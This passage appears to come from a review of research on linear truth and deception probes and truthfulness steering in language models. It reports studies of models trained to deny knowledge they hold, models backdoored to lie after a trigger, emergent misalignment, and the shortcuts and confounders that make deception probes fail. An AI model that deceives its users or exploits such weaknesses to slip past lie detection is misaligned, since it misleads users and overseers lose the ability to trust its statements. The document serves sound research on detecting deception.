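The knowledge direction targets the difference that makes one denial a lie and another honest. Al Zami and colleagues used 60 general questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places. They placed a ready-made denial after every question and recorded the activations during the reply. They then subtracted:

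*w* = μ(answer known) − μ(answer unknowable)

Each question appeared with the same two versions of the denial, so the wording of the reply couldn't separate the groups. There were 240 examples in all.

In the table above, the knowledge direction beat the random ones clearly on Llama and Mistral and narrowly on Qwen. It did not beat them on Gemma, but 34 lies are too few to draw a firm conclusion. The Mistral result is the strongest because it comes from 1,223 identical replies, and the knowledge direction also scored 0.073 higher than the ordinary probe there. On Llama, those two scores were too close to distinguish.

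These results count against the idea that probes detect only the style of an answer. They don't establish that the direction detects knowledge, because the questions still differed. For example, a model may know more answers in chemistry than in biology, so a direction that separated those subjects could partly separate lies from honest denials. The questions used to build the direction had the same weakness. A classifier given only their text distinguished known from unknowable questions 95% of the time, and 86% of the time in a second set of more closely matched pairs. To rule this out, researchers would need to compare a model's denial of the same fact before and after the model learned it.

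Outside the matched replies, the knowledge direction also depends on wording. The direction's AUROC on all 2,139 of Llama's answers to the hazardous questions was 0.865, but it fell to 0.349 when the researchers removed the part of the direction that distinguished denials from claims of knowledge. On the identical replies, the same adjustment left the AUROC almost unchanged, at 0.792.

Another test used a version of Llama trained to know a user's gender but deny knowing it. Both its lies and its honest answers were denials. When the researchers built and tested the knowledge direction in this model, it had an AUROC of 0.861, slightly above 0.824, the threshold for the top random directions. When they built and tested it in the original Llama on the same conversations, the AUROC was only 0.629. This gap suggests that the signal did not come entirely from the text. But the same test on Mistral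 gave 0.440, and the lies and honest answers also differed in topic, so the evidence that the direction detects hidden knowledge is mixed.

### Deception as a subject

A probe can also respond to a text's topic rather than to whether the writer is being deceptive. In 2025, researchers at Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception in AI systems, found that their deception probe responded partly to scenarios related to deception. Al Zami and colleagues cite this as one of several known shortcuts. A probe with this shortcut could flag a reporter's accurate account of a fraud and miss a lie about when a meeting started. Controlling for style would not remove the problem, because it could arise even if both texts were written in the same style.

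One way to detect such shortcuts is to give a conversation containing lies to a model that didn't write it. Al Zami and colleagues did this with versions of Llama trained to give false answers after a trigger. When the trigger was a greeting, the knowledge direction had an AUROC of 0.943 in the model that wrote the lies and 0.937 in the original model, which only processed the conversation. The trigger was visible in the text, so the high score was no evidence that the direction had detected the act of lying.

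Persona directions may also respond to a manner that often accompanies deception. Al Zami and colleagues built one direction from flatterers and blunt critics, with no characters whose role was to deceive. On Llama, excluding the hazardous questions, this direction had an average AUROC of 0.936 on the remaining sets of lies, compared with 0.917 for the direction that included the deceptive characters. The two directions may share some information about lying, because flatterers often say things they don't believe, but they may also share an ingratiating tone.

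A probe that ranks answers well on a new subject can still miss lies at a cut-off set on other material. An ordinary probe at Llama's middle layer had an AUROC of 0.936 on the hazardous questions, yet it flagged none of the 139 lies at a cut-off that flagged 1% of answers to everyday requests. The lies scored higher than most honest answers in the same dataset, but they all fell below the cut-off.

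Some information about deception carries over between datasets. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026), probes for Llama-3.1-8B used only a small selection of principal components from the training activations. With the right selection, they performed nearly as well on three unfamiliar deception datasets as probes trained on those datasets. This suggests that some of Kumar's transfer failures came from how the probes combined the available signals, rather than from the lack of a shared signal. The shared signal could represent falsehood, but it could also represent an instruction to deceive or a conversation about deception.

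## What happens to probes when the model plays a role

Llama 3.3 70B answers correctly when a user asks whether the Earth is round. If the prompt begins "You are a staunch flat-earther", it answers that the Earth is flat. The model still has the correct fact, but the prompt makes it imitate an unreliable writer, one of the many kinds of writers in its training data. This makes role-play a good test of what a probe tracks.

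### True according to whom

An experimenter must first decide whether to label statements by the character's beliefs or by the facts. When a model plays a flat-earther, "The Earth is flat" is an honest statement and "The Earth is round" would be a lie, even though the first is false and the second is true. On such statements, a probe that followed the character's beliefs would look perfect if the labels were based on those beliefs and reversed if they were based on the facts.

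von Klinski and colleagues label answers by the model's default belief, meaning the position it takes consistently as a helpful assistant with no incentive to lie. To establish it, they sampled five answers to each question under an ordinary assistant prompt, and they discarded questions on which the assistant disagreed with the facts. By this standard, a flat-earther's sincere error counts as a lie. That departs from the traditional definition of lying, but the researchers chose it for safety reasons, since a false answer misinforms the user whatever the model's reason for giving it.

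Other standards are reasonable for other purposes. Bao and colleagues, for example, distinguish factual correctness from agreement with a passage in the prompt. A faithful summary of a false article agrees with the passage but is factually incorrect. Default belief also excludes cases of ignorance, because it covers only questions the assistant gets right.

### Fifteen characters with false beliefs

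von Klinski and colleagues created 15 characters whose beliefs contradict the facts. Some exist in the real world, such as an astrologer and a conspiracy theorist. Others come from fiction, such as a wizard from the Harry Potter books, or from history, such as a medieval physician. An automated system based on Claude Opus 4.8 wrote about 100 yes-or-no questions for each. The prompts could describe the character but couldn't tell the model how to answer.

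Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B each answered in one short sentence, once as the assistant and once as the character. After a human review, 1,486 questions remained, which gives 8,916 on-policy responses (two per model for each question).

The researchers then tested eight earlier probes, one of them in two versions. When each answer followed the prompt that had produced it, most of the probes reached AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama. But every true answer followed the assistant prompt and every false one followed a character prompt, so a probe could have reached 1.0 from the prompt alone.

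To remove this clue, the researchers put both answers after the character's prompt. A conspiracy theorist, for instance, now either claims that the government faked the Moon landing or gives the assistant's original reply that the landing was real. As a control, they put both answers after the assistant prompt. The table shows AUROCs on Llama for five of the earlier probes and a new one they designed.

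| What the probe learned from | Each answer after its own prompt | Both after the character's prompt | Both after the assistant prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts following an instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.819 |
| The model's replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.991 |
| Stories in which a character has a motive to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.893 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.976 |
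| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.986 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 0.978 |

That probe's training examples differed only in the instruction, so it could separate them without using the answer. Its score therefore fell to 0.438, around chance, once the prompts matched.

For the "Did you lie?" probe, Cooney and colleagues ask the model that question after each answer and read the activations at its reply. With the same pairs of answers, the AUROC was 0.991 after the assistant prompt and 0.328 after the character's, so the style of the answers can't explain the change. A plausible explanation is that the model replies to the question in character, since a flat-earther who says the Earth is round is lying by their own standards.

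Two of the earlier probes held steady when both answers followed the character's prompt. But the one trained on statements in a chat scored much lower on the other models, with 0.668 on Gemma 3 and 0.215 on Gemma 4. The probe trained on paired replies stayed above 0.93 on both.

These scores rule out a simple form of the writer-reliability interpretation. A detector that inferred the writer's reliability from the prompt alone would give both answers the same score after a character's prompt, so its AUROC would be 0.5. The best probes score far above 0.5, and the worst rank the answers backwards.

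### Likelihood, a character's beliefs and obedience

When a model plays a flat-earther, a true answer is also unlikely and disobeys the prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues built three datasets to find out which of these properties the probes follow. Each dataset sets truth against one possible confounder.

- **Likelihood.** The model sees a quiz in which false answers earn points, with earlier rounds mostly answered falsely. In every test example, the false answer is then the more probable one.
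- **A character's beliefs.** The prompt describes Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13, and adds that the reply may agree or disagree with Nora. The probe scores the answers 42 and 13.
- **Compliance.** The prompt asks for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", breaks this rule, while the wrong answer, "[11]", follows it. Other examples require round brackets, so a preference for one kind of bracket wouldn't help.

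A probe that follows truth should score near 1 on all three tests, while one that follows the confounder should score near 0. These are the results for the same six probes on Llama:

| What the probe learned from | Likelihood | Character's beliefs | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts following an instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| The model's replies to "Did you lie?" | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
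| Stories in which a character has a motive to deceive | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| New probe | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Nearly every earlier probe scored wrong answers in the right brackets above right answers in the wrong ones. The only exception, at 0.956, was a probe built from a single question about whether the model was being deceptive, and it had ranked the characters' answers backwards in the first experiment. A wrong sum is a much clearer sign of an unreliable writer than a wrong bracket, so a reliability detector should have preferred "(13)". This counts against the argument that these probes were tracking the writer's reliability because an assistant that ignores a formatting rule looks careless.

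The high scores on the likelihood test are less convincing than they look, because each quiz question comes with a line giving the correct answer, such as "Factual assessment: Yes". A probe could score well by detecting whether the reply matches that line, without using anything the model already knew.

Compliance is also a weaker explanation for the other models. Of the nine earlier probe versions, eight scored below 0.5 on the compliance test with Llama and seven with Gemma 3, but only four with Gemma 4. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.99 on all three tests but fell to 0.171 when both answers followed a character's prompt. The researchers conclude that other confounders probably remain. One candidate is speaking in character. The Nora test hardly measures this, because its prompt only reports what Nora thinks and leaves the model free to disagree.

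The new probe gives better evidence that obedience matters, because it changes the training data. It uses templated facts about cities, Spanish words and chemical symbols, some of them negated. It adds questions preceded by an instruction to answer wrongly, such as "Does Oxygen have the symbol O?" after an instruction always to answer "No". The reply "Yes" still counts as true, even though it disobeys the instruction and the model gives it a very low probability. On Llama, a version trained with these questions but without the chemical facts reached 0.975 after the characters' prompts, compared with 0.885 for an otherwise identical probe trained without the questions. The perfect scores on the likelihood and compliance tests are less impressive, because the researchers chose the training questions to separate truth from likelihood and compliance.

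### Whether style could give the answers away

The assistant wrote all the true answers in this dataset and the characters wrote all the false ones, so true and false answers may still differ in style, even when both follow the same prompt. In the Moon landing example, the assistant cites "expert consensus", while the conspiracy theorist begins "It's obvious that". A probe could therefore do well by recognising the assistant's measured prose, without detecting truth.

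The new probe had little opportunity to learn that cue, because its training statements come from templates and the other training answers are only "Yes" or "No". It could still have learned style indirectly, if false statements and a conspiracy theorist's tone both lead the model to infer an unreliable writer. The questions that instruct the model to answer wrongly make this less likely. An obedient assistant would answer them wrongly, so a wrong answer is little evidence that the writer is unreliable, yet the probe has to give it a low score.

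The indirect route is still possible, because two-thirds of the training data are ordinary statements. Researchers could test it directly by asking the models to write true answers in the conspiracy theorist's voice and false ones in the assistant's.

The new probe was weakest on fictional characters. After the wizard prompt, its AUROC was 0.892 on Llama but only 0.693 on Gemma 3. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that models were trained on so much text about these fictional worlds that facts about them have become entangled with facts about the real world. This would fit the earlier finding that truth probes classify claims about Frodo and Mordor as true.

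### Beliefs that a historical figure would have held

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) controlled style more tightly. They chose 15 historical characters, including Charles Darwin and Marie Curie, and had Claude write 120 false statements that each character would have accepted and 120 that the character would have rejected. Darwin, for example, would have accepted that an invisible ether carries light, but not that the Sun orbits the Earth. All the statements were short and declarative, with no hedging and no "I", and the two sets covered similar topics.

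A truth probe should give both sets low scores whatever role the model plays. If the probe tracked the character's beliefs instead, the scores of statements Darwin would have accepted should rise towards those of true statements.

Training the models to play a character barely changed how the probes scored falsehoods that the character accepts. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 300 answers in each character's voice, after which it identified itself as the character 98% of the time. On a scale where 0 is the average score of false statements and 1 is the average score of true ones, the scores of the accepted falsehoods rose by 0.05 on Llama and by 0.04 on the smaller Qwen 3 8B.

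The models' behaviour fits these small shifts. When a user objected that many experts disagreed, the trained Llama defended the accepted falsehoods only 14% of the time, compared with 65% for statements that were true both then and now. In an example from Sturgeon and colleagues, the model stays in character as Darwin but withdraws a claim about the ether, saying "I confess I am no physicist".

Sturgeon and colleagues also report that, under every method of inducing a role, the probe's scores for accepted falsehoods rose relative to those for rejected ones. After the further training, the gap was 0.93 on the probe's raw scale, mostly because the scores for rejected statements fell. With a retrained probe and the 0-to-1 scale, the gap at the same layer was −0.03. Because this selective shift changes sign with the method of measurement, it isn't strong evidence that light role-play alters what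 the probe follows.

More intensive training had a clearer effect. Open Character Training teaches a model a written description of a character's outlook, then trains it on the character's reflections about itself. After this training, Llama defended 62% of the accepted falsehoods. Their scores rose by 0.20 relative to those of the rejected falsehoods, measured on the same scale with the same kind of retrained probe.

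Another probe, trained to tell accepted falsehoods from rejected ones, was 95% accurate. Its direction was almost at right angles to the truth direction, with a cosine similarity of −0.003. Sturgeon and colleagues take this as evidence that what a character would endorse is separate from what is true. The cosine alone is weak support, because Ying and colleagues showed that directions at right angles can still give similar scores. The new probe may also have learned to recognise outdated science rather than a character's opinions. The truth probe's scores are more persuasive, averaging −1.10 for accepted falsehoods and −0.97 for rejected ones, but 0.41 for true statements that the characters would have accepted.

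We can learn less from these experiments about how a probe treats an unreliable speaker, because the statements appeared in the user's message and didn't come from the character. In one analysis, a character prompt lowered the average score of every kind of statement, even obvious truths, as we might expect if the model represented its whole context as unreliable. But that analysis used layer 30, where the probe couldn't separate true statements from false ones in chat format, so the drop is hard to interpret.

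### Emergent misalignment

Narrow training, for example on insecure code, can cause broad misbehaviour, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Sturgeon and colleagues produced it by training Llama on bad medical advice. The model gave misaligned answers to only 6% of open-ended questions, but its truth representation changed much more than under role-play. Scores for false statements that denied atrocities or praised their perpetrators rose by 0.28 on the 0-to-1 scale, although the training data was about medicine.

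The change also rotated the truth direction, and the old and new probes had a cosine similarity of 0.58. Retraining the probe could have created the effect, so the researchers repeated the measurement with the original probe. The rise for atrocity denial was then larger, 0.48 rather than 0.29.

After training on 7,049 examples each, the misaligned Llama showed a rise of 0.44 and a Llama trained to play the mathematician Ada Lovelace showed a rise of 0.17. With 4,000 examples, Qwen showed almost no rise in either case. The misalignment and role-play experiments scored different statements, so their results aren't strictly comparable.

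Emergent misalignment is weaker evidence for the writer-reliability reading than it first appears. The model seems to have adopted a worse character, and its truth scores have changed, but the scores for false statements about ordinary facts, such as Paris being the capital of Germany, rose by only 0.01. A general change in how the model represented reliability should have affected these scores too. The probe seems instead to have followed a change in particular beliefs, or in how plausible the model finds certain claims.

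Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues found a connection that seems to run the other way in *Knowingly Wrong* (2026). They trained copies of Qwen3.6-27B to assert one false fact each, with no harmful content. Across 12 facts, the further a model's truth probe still placed the true version above the false one, the more misaligned the model was, with a correlation of 0.96. When the training text described a world in which the false fact was true, the models came to represent that fact as truer, and 11 of the 12 were less misaligned.

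The two studies are compatible because they applied their probes to different statements. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues scored the fact they had trained the model to assert, while Sturgeon and colleagues scored claims about atrocities that weren't in the training data. A model that repeatedly asserts something it represents as false may shift towards a dishonest character, and may then adopt other beliefs that go with that character. This is speculative, but it would explain why the same false fact does less damage inside a coherent story.

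Surface features of the training data may account for some of these effects. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few well-behaved examples seemed to cure misalignment almost at once, but that this apparent cure was largely due to differences in response length. After the researchers equalised the lengths, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

### Truth directions depend on context

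A role is only one kind of context that can change a probe's output. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, placed premises before the statement they were scoring. On school science questions, a probe fitted to Llama-2-7B without premises gave answers an average probability of 0.50 on their own, 0.78 after a supporting premise and 0.24 after a contradicting one. Those shifts are sensible, but an unrelated premise changed the score 90% as much as a relevant one, and a string of random characters changed it 104% as much. Training the probe with premises roughly halved these errors.

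Context can also change the truth direction itself. *How Context Shapes Truth* measured the angle between the directions with and without a supporting text. The directions were almost at right angles in early layers and closest in middle layers, but never coincided. The angle was larger when the text contradicted what the model had learned in training.

Results from instructing a model to deceive are harder to interpret. Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, told Llama-3.1-8B to assess statements incorrectly, and its accuracy on simple facts fell from 97% to 10%. Probes could still predict whether the model would answer "True" or "False", and Long and colleagues infer that the factual signal survived the instruction. But the probes predicted the model's output rather than the statement's truth, so they may have detected the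 answer the model was about to give.

The largest changes occur during conversations. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested Gemma 3 27B on yes-or-no questions and fitted probes to its activations at the answer. When a user announced that it was "opposite day", factual answers began to score below false ones. They therefore added opposite-day examples to the probes' training data, much as von Klinski and colleagues added orders to answer wrongly.

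The improved probe still failed in longer role-plays. In one, the model promoted the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. By the end, the probe scored false answers about chakras above factual ones, while its scores for basic science stayed roughly the same. The model's own answers changed in the same way, with accuracy falling from 78% to 0% on the chakra questions but only from 99% to 95% on general facts.

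When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the probe scores flipped back and forth depending on which side was speaking. Science fiction stories had much less effect, even when they were about the same subject. To flip the scores, false claims therefore had to be presented as the model's own statements, not just as text it was reading, although the effect was similar when another model had written them.

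This pattern is hard to reconcile with a probe that rates the writer as a whole. Someone who claims to be a god is an unreliable source on most subjects, but the probe still separated true from false answers about science and reversed only where the character had taken a position. Some probes therefore depend on who is speaking, as Mahadik and Skapars assume when they use persona directions to detect lies. These probes follow something closer to whether a statement fits the speaker's views than to whether the speaker is usually right, and a well-spoken character can reverse them as easily as a careless one.

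It isn't clear why training on reversed answers protected one probe but not the other. Von Klinski and colleagues read the activations at the marker that ends the assistant's turn, while Lampinen and colleagues read them at the word "Yes" or "No". The conversations also differed, since von Klinski and colleagues tested only single questions after a one-line prompt. They say that models often drift into false beliefs over many turns, and that they haven't yet tested their probe in that setting.

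## What truthfulness steering changes in a model's answers

Truthfulness steering changes a model's activations while it writes, whereas a probe only reads them, so the steered answers are another source of evidence about what a truth direction represents. If the direction represents whether statements are true, steering along it should correct errors. If it represents a kind of writer, steering should make the model sound like that kind of writer, and any gain in accuracy would depend on how often such writers are right.

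### How to steer a model

The developer begins by choosing where to intervene. This can be an entire layer or a few attention heads, the parallel units within a layer that each fetch information from earlier tokens. The next step is to compute a vector *v* from true and false answers, usually as a difference of means. The developer then adds this vector to the activation *h* as the model writes:

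*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

The number α sets the size of the shift. In the earlier two-number example, the difference of means was (2, 0) and the constant was −4, so an activation of (0.5, 3) scores −3, which counts as "false". With α = 1.5, steering moves the activation to (3.5, 3), which scores 3, or "true". The score has to rise because the same vector defines both the probe and the shift, so the rise doesn't show whether the model will then write something true.

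The steering vector is the same for every question, so it can't supply the answer to any of them. At best, it makes the model favour a right answer it could already have produced. Averaging also removes most of what is specific to each training question and keeps whatever the true answers have in common. That could be truth, but it could also be careful wording or the denials common among TruthfulQA's true answers.

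Li, Patel and colleagues introduced the best-known version of the technique in *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023). They fitted a truth probe to each attention head, using answers from TruthfulQA, and shifted only the 48 heads with the most accurate probes. This raised Alpaca's score on TruthfulQA from 32.5% to 65.1%. Shifting the heads in random directions helped much less, so the gain didn't come just from disturbing the model.

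As the researchers increased α, the model replied "I have no comment" more often, and they describe a trade-off between truthfulness and helpfulness. The method produced small gains on three tests of ordinary knowledge. *Inference-Time Intervention* also reports that the style of the answers barely changed, which would count against the writer-reliability reading, but it gives no measurement of style.

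### What each reading predicts

Suppose a user asks "does gum rly stay in ur stomach 7 yrs??" and the unsteered model replies "yep 7 yrs lol". A steering vector that changed only whether the answer is true might produce "nah it comes out in a few days lol". A vector that changed the kind of writer the model imitates might produce "No. Gum resists digestion, but it normally passes through the body within days." Both replies are correct, so a benchmark that scores only truth would rate the two vectors equally. A third vector might make the model cautious, so that it replies "I'm not sure."

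| What the vector shifts | Popular misconceptions | Ordinary facts | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth of the statement | More correct answers | More correct answers, if the model knows the facts | Can stay the same |
| Kind of writer | Largest gains, because careful and careless writers disagree | Smaller gains, because most writers agree | Changes in register, hedging and refusals |
| Caution | Fewer false answers, but no more correct ones | Fewer answers of any kind | More refusals |

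A steering vector can't help with a fact the model never learned, so small gains in the column on ordinary facts are weak evidence for the writer-reliability reading unless researchers have checked that the model knows the answers.

### Truthfulness and informativeness

TruthfulQA counts "I have no comment" as truthful, so a model could score 100% by never answering a question. Researchers therefore also score whether each answer is informative, and many multiply the two percentages. But a model can still raise this product by declining some questions. A model that answers 100 questions informatively and gets 50 right has a product of 50%. If it instead declines 30 of the questions it got wrong, 80% of its answers are truthful and 70% are informative. The product rises to 56%, although the model gives no new correct answers.

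Two recent studies report the percentages separately. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) introduces a feedback method that measures how far an activation already lies along the truth direction and adds only enough to reach a target. In *REAL*, Zhan, Liu and colleagues (2025) kept the usual kind of vector but chose the attention heads by training a small network on each one to find those that best separate true answers from false ones. The first four rows of the table come from the feedback study and the last four from *REAL*.

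| Model | Steering method | Truthful, before → after | Informative, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Inference-time intervention | 47.4% → 59.1% | 97.4% → 90.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | Feedback | 47.4% → 65.8% | 97.4% → 96.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Inference-time intervention | 57.0% → 55.9% | 97.0% → 95.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Feedback | 57.0% → 86.8% | 97.0% → 97.6% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Inference-time intervention | 33.3% → 54.6% | 5.3% → 6.2% |
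| Llama-2-7B-Chat | New choice of heads | 33.3% → 77.6% | 5.3% → 27.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Inference-time intervention | 76.1% → 57.5% | 22.7% → 25.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | New choice of heads | 76.1% → 80.6% | 22.7% → 39.8% |

Caution can't explain the best of these results. After feedback steering, 86.8% of Qwen2.5-32B's answers were truthful and 97.6% were informative, so at least 84.4% must have been both. Before steering, at most 57.0% were both, so steering raised the share by at least 27 percentage points. The same calculation is much less reassuring for Llama-2-7B-Chat with the new choice of heads, where the share of answers that were both truthful and informative could be anywhere from 5.2% to 27.6%.

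Inference-time intervention made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct less truthful by almost 19 points. Zhan and colleagues suspect the cause is the design of this model's attention, in which groups of heads share part of their computation. Too much steering can also reverse the benefit. In a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, unsteered Llama-2-7B-Chat chose the correct answer 28.5% of the time. Inference-time intervention raised this to 35.2% at a strength of 10 but lowered it to 26.1% at 20 and 21.9% at 30.

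The percentages depend heavily on who judges the answers and how the experimenter prompts the model. Unsteered Gemma-2-2B was 51% truthful and 96% informative in the feedback study. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same unsteered model was 70% truthful. The model's combined score of 38.5% in that paper implies that it was only 55% informative.

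Pham and colleagues' results also show that a combined score can rise without the model becoming more truthful. Their best version of steering raised Gemma's combined score from 38.5% to 42.7% by making its answers more informative, while the share of truthful answers fell from 70% to 67.5%. They tested on only about 40 questions, so that fall amounts to a single answer.

Liu (2023), in *Truthfulness in Large Language Models*, improved a model's accuracy by using a linear probe to lower its confidence in wrong answers, but the same probe was less effective at steering it towards correct answers.

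### Results on other kinds of question

The feedback study also tested the steered models on MMLU's multiple-choice exam questions. Steering Qwen2.5-32B towards truthfulness lowered its MMLU score from 82.8% to 75.4%, and Qwen2.5-14B's score fell by about as much. Llama-3-8B's score hardly changed. A vector that made models prefer true statements in general shouldn't make them worse at choosing true answers.

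The method doesn't necessarily cause this damage. Qwen2.5-32B's MMLU score stayed at about 82.5% when the researchers used the method to make the model less toxic. The truthfulness vector may partly steer the model away from obvious answers, which helps on questions that invite a myth but hurts on an exam where the obvious answer is often right. Truthfulness may also have needed stronger steering than toxicity did. The researchers tuned the settings for each goal without considering MMLU, so a gentler setting might have kept some of the gain with a smaller drop in MMLU.

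Other results are more favourable to the statement-truth reading. Zhan and colleagues reused the heads they had chosen on TruthfulQA for questions that require a model to link several facts or work out family relationships. Steering raised the share of answers that exactly matched the expected one, a measure that gives no credit for refusals or a more careful tone. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) uses an even stricter test on trivia questions, counting steering as successful only when it replaces a wrong answer with the expected one. A vector that only made the model more cautious would fail this test, but one that made it write like an encyclopedia could still pass.

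Steering can change which fact a model asserts. In another experiment, Zhan and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B passages that contradicted what it had learned in training. Without steering, 26.6% of its answers matched its own knowledge and 42.7% matched the passage. Steering towards its own knowledge raised the first figure to 49.3%, and steering towards the passage raised the second to 80.2%. The model could evidently produce both answers, and steering helped to select one. It selected by source rather than by truth, since steering towards the passage made the model less accurate in this test.

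Tests of honesty under pressure come closest to checking whether steering helps when the model already knows the answer. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) applied three versions of honesty steering to Llama 3.3 70B and tested it on MASK, which compares a model's statements with its beliefs. The share of honest answers rose from 53.6% to between 75.5% and 81.2%. The gains were largest when the model knew the fact or the prompt supplied it, and smaller on questions about statistics.

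This pattern is consistent with a vector that brings the model's answers closer to what it represents as true. The vector could equally be inducing an honest persona, because an honest character would also resist pressure to lie. MASK tests honesty rather than accuracy, so the result doesn't show that the vector would correct false answers that the model represents as true.

### Side effects on style and behaviour

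Studies of truthfulness steering rarely measure the style of the answers. The feedback study, for example, does not separately measure writing quality in its truthfulness tests and relies on the informativeness score to catch nonsense. The best measurements come from work on steering in general.

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three models towards one behaviour at a time and had another model score the answers on 67 behaviours. Each vector changed between 22 and 33 other behaviours on average, usually by about a quarter of a point or slightly less on a four-point scale. Random vectors changed the scores by only about 0.007 points.

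One pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation in side effects. It ranged from answers with more explanation and initiative to terse ones. In unsteered answers, the main pattern accounted for at most 10% of the variation. Steering therefore tends to change how much a model elaborates, even when the developer is trying to change something else. Length alone doesn't explain this, since it accounted for at most 19% of the measured effects.

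If truthfulness vectors have the same side effect, they could change a TruthfulQA score without changing what the model represents as true. A short answer makes fewer claims, so it has fewer chances to be wrong, while a longer one may count as more informative. Steering for another trait can also change how often a model hedges. Ong and colleagues found that steering Gemma-3-4B towards thoroughness made it express uncertainty more often, while steering it towards expressing uncertainty made it less thorough.

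In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) compared steering and ordinary prompting as ways to produce 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, including personality traits, misaligned behaviour such as deception, and imitations of famous scientists. GPT-4.1 scored each answer from 0 to 100 for how well it showed the intended behaviour.

| Target | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
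| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Social types, such as vegans and pirates | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Llama imitated Marie Curie well when prompted, so it must know enough about her to do so, but the steering vector failed to draw out that knowledge. Bas and Novak conclude that steering changes a model's dispositions and style but can't supply the substance of an identity. If truthfulness steering works the same way, it would be better at making a model careful than at making it recall particular facts.

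Their results don't fit a simple division between style and knowledge, though. Imitating a pirate is mostly a matter of style, yet steering did much worse than prompting on the group that included pirates. Steering also often did worse at making the model write in capital letters, which requires no knowledge. The study measured imitation rather than factual accuracy. The behaviour closest to truthfulness was the tendency to invent facts, which steering increased by more than 60 points relative to prompting. Making a model less accurate is easier than making it more accurate, so this result is weak evidence about whether steering can make a model more truthful.

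Steering also made the answers much worse. Their relevance averaged 44 out of 100, compared with about 80 for prompting, and their coherence averaged 49, compared with about 88. Bas and Novak steered at a single layer and tried strengths up to 20. Quality fell steadily as strength increased, so carefully tuned steering would probably do less harm.

### Why steering is unreliable

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested steering vectors on the chat version of Llama-2-7B, using 36 sets of multiple-choice questions, each about a different behaviour or attitude. On average the vectors made the intended answer more likely, but they made it less likely on about a third of the questions. That share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour.

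Steering worked best when the activation differences between paired answers pointed in similar directions across the training examples. If the differences for two pairs are (2, 1) and (2, −1), their average, (2, 0), has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with each, so it represents both well. If they are (1, 3) and (1, −3), the average is (1, 0) and the similarity is only 0.32, because averaging cancels most of the difference in each pair. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, the follow-up study, concludes that adding a constant vector is a poor way to produce the behaviour when the differences vary this much in direction.

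If a model represented the truth of every statement along one strong direction, the training differences averaged into a steering vector should agree closely. If it represented truth differently in each subject, averaging would weaken the truth signal and leave more of any feature that stayed constant, such as a formal tone. The vector could then change the style of answers consistently while correcting only some of them.

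### What a successful intervention proves

A vector can make a model's answers more truthful without representing truth. In *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), for example, ready-made vectors for a Skeptic and a Judge persona reduced sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users, about as well as a vector designed for that purpose. With either persona, the model still gave the right fact in all 16 tests, half of which began with a true claim and half with a false one. Sixteen tests aren't many, since a model that was right only 83% of the time would have about a 5% chance of passing them all.

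The Skeptic also shows that wording can change without the answer changing. It responded to both an opinion and a false factual claim with "I must respectfully disagree", but in the opinion example the model's recorded multiple-choice answer was the same as before. A judge who looked only for signs of disagreement would have wrongly counted this as a changed answer.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, make a more general argument. The later layers of a model may ignore some directions in its activations. If *J* is the matrix that converts a small shift in the activations into a change in the output, and *v*₀ is a direction for which *Jv*₀ = 0, then

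*J*(*v* + *v*₀) = *Jv*

so the two vectors have the same effect. For example, if the later layers ignored the second of two numbers, (2, 0) and (2, 5) would produce identical answers despite pointing 68 degrees apart. No test of the answers could reveal which was the "real" truth direction.

The argument is sound for small shifts, but the experiments support it less well. Venkatesh and Kurapath added random vectors at right angles to a truthfulness vector and found almost no difference in how truthful a text classifier rated the answers. But the classifier didn't check facts, and it didn't detect changes in the model's raw output scores. In Qwen, adding a random vector as long as the truthfulness vector changed those scores slightly more than the original steering had (118 units, compared with 113).

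Ignored directions are also a smaller problem for this question than they seem, because vectors that differ only in a part the model ignores must change its answers through the part they share, and that part represents either truth or something else. Truth, caution and a reliable persona pose a harder problem because they can all raise the same score through different mechanisms.

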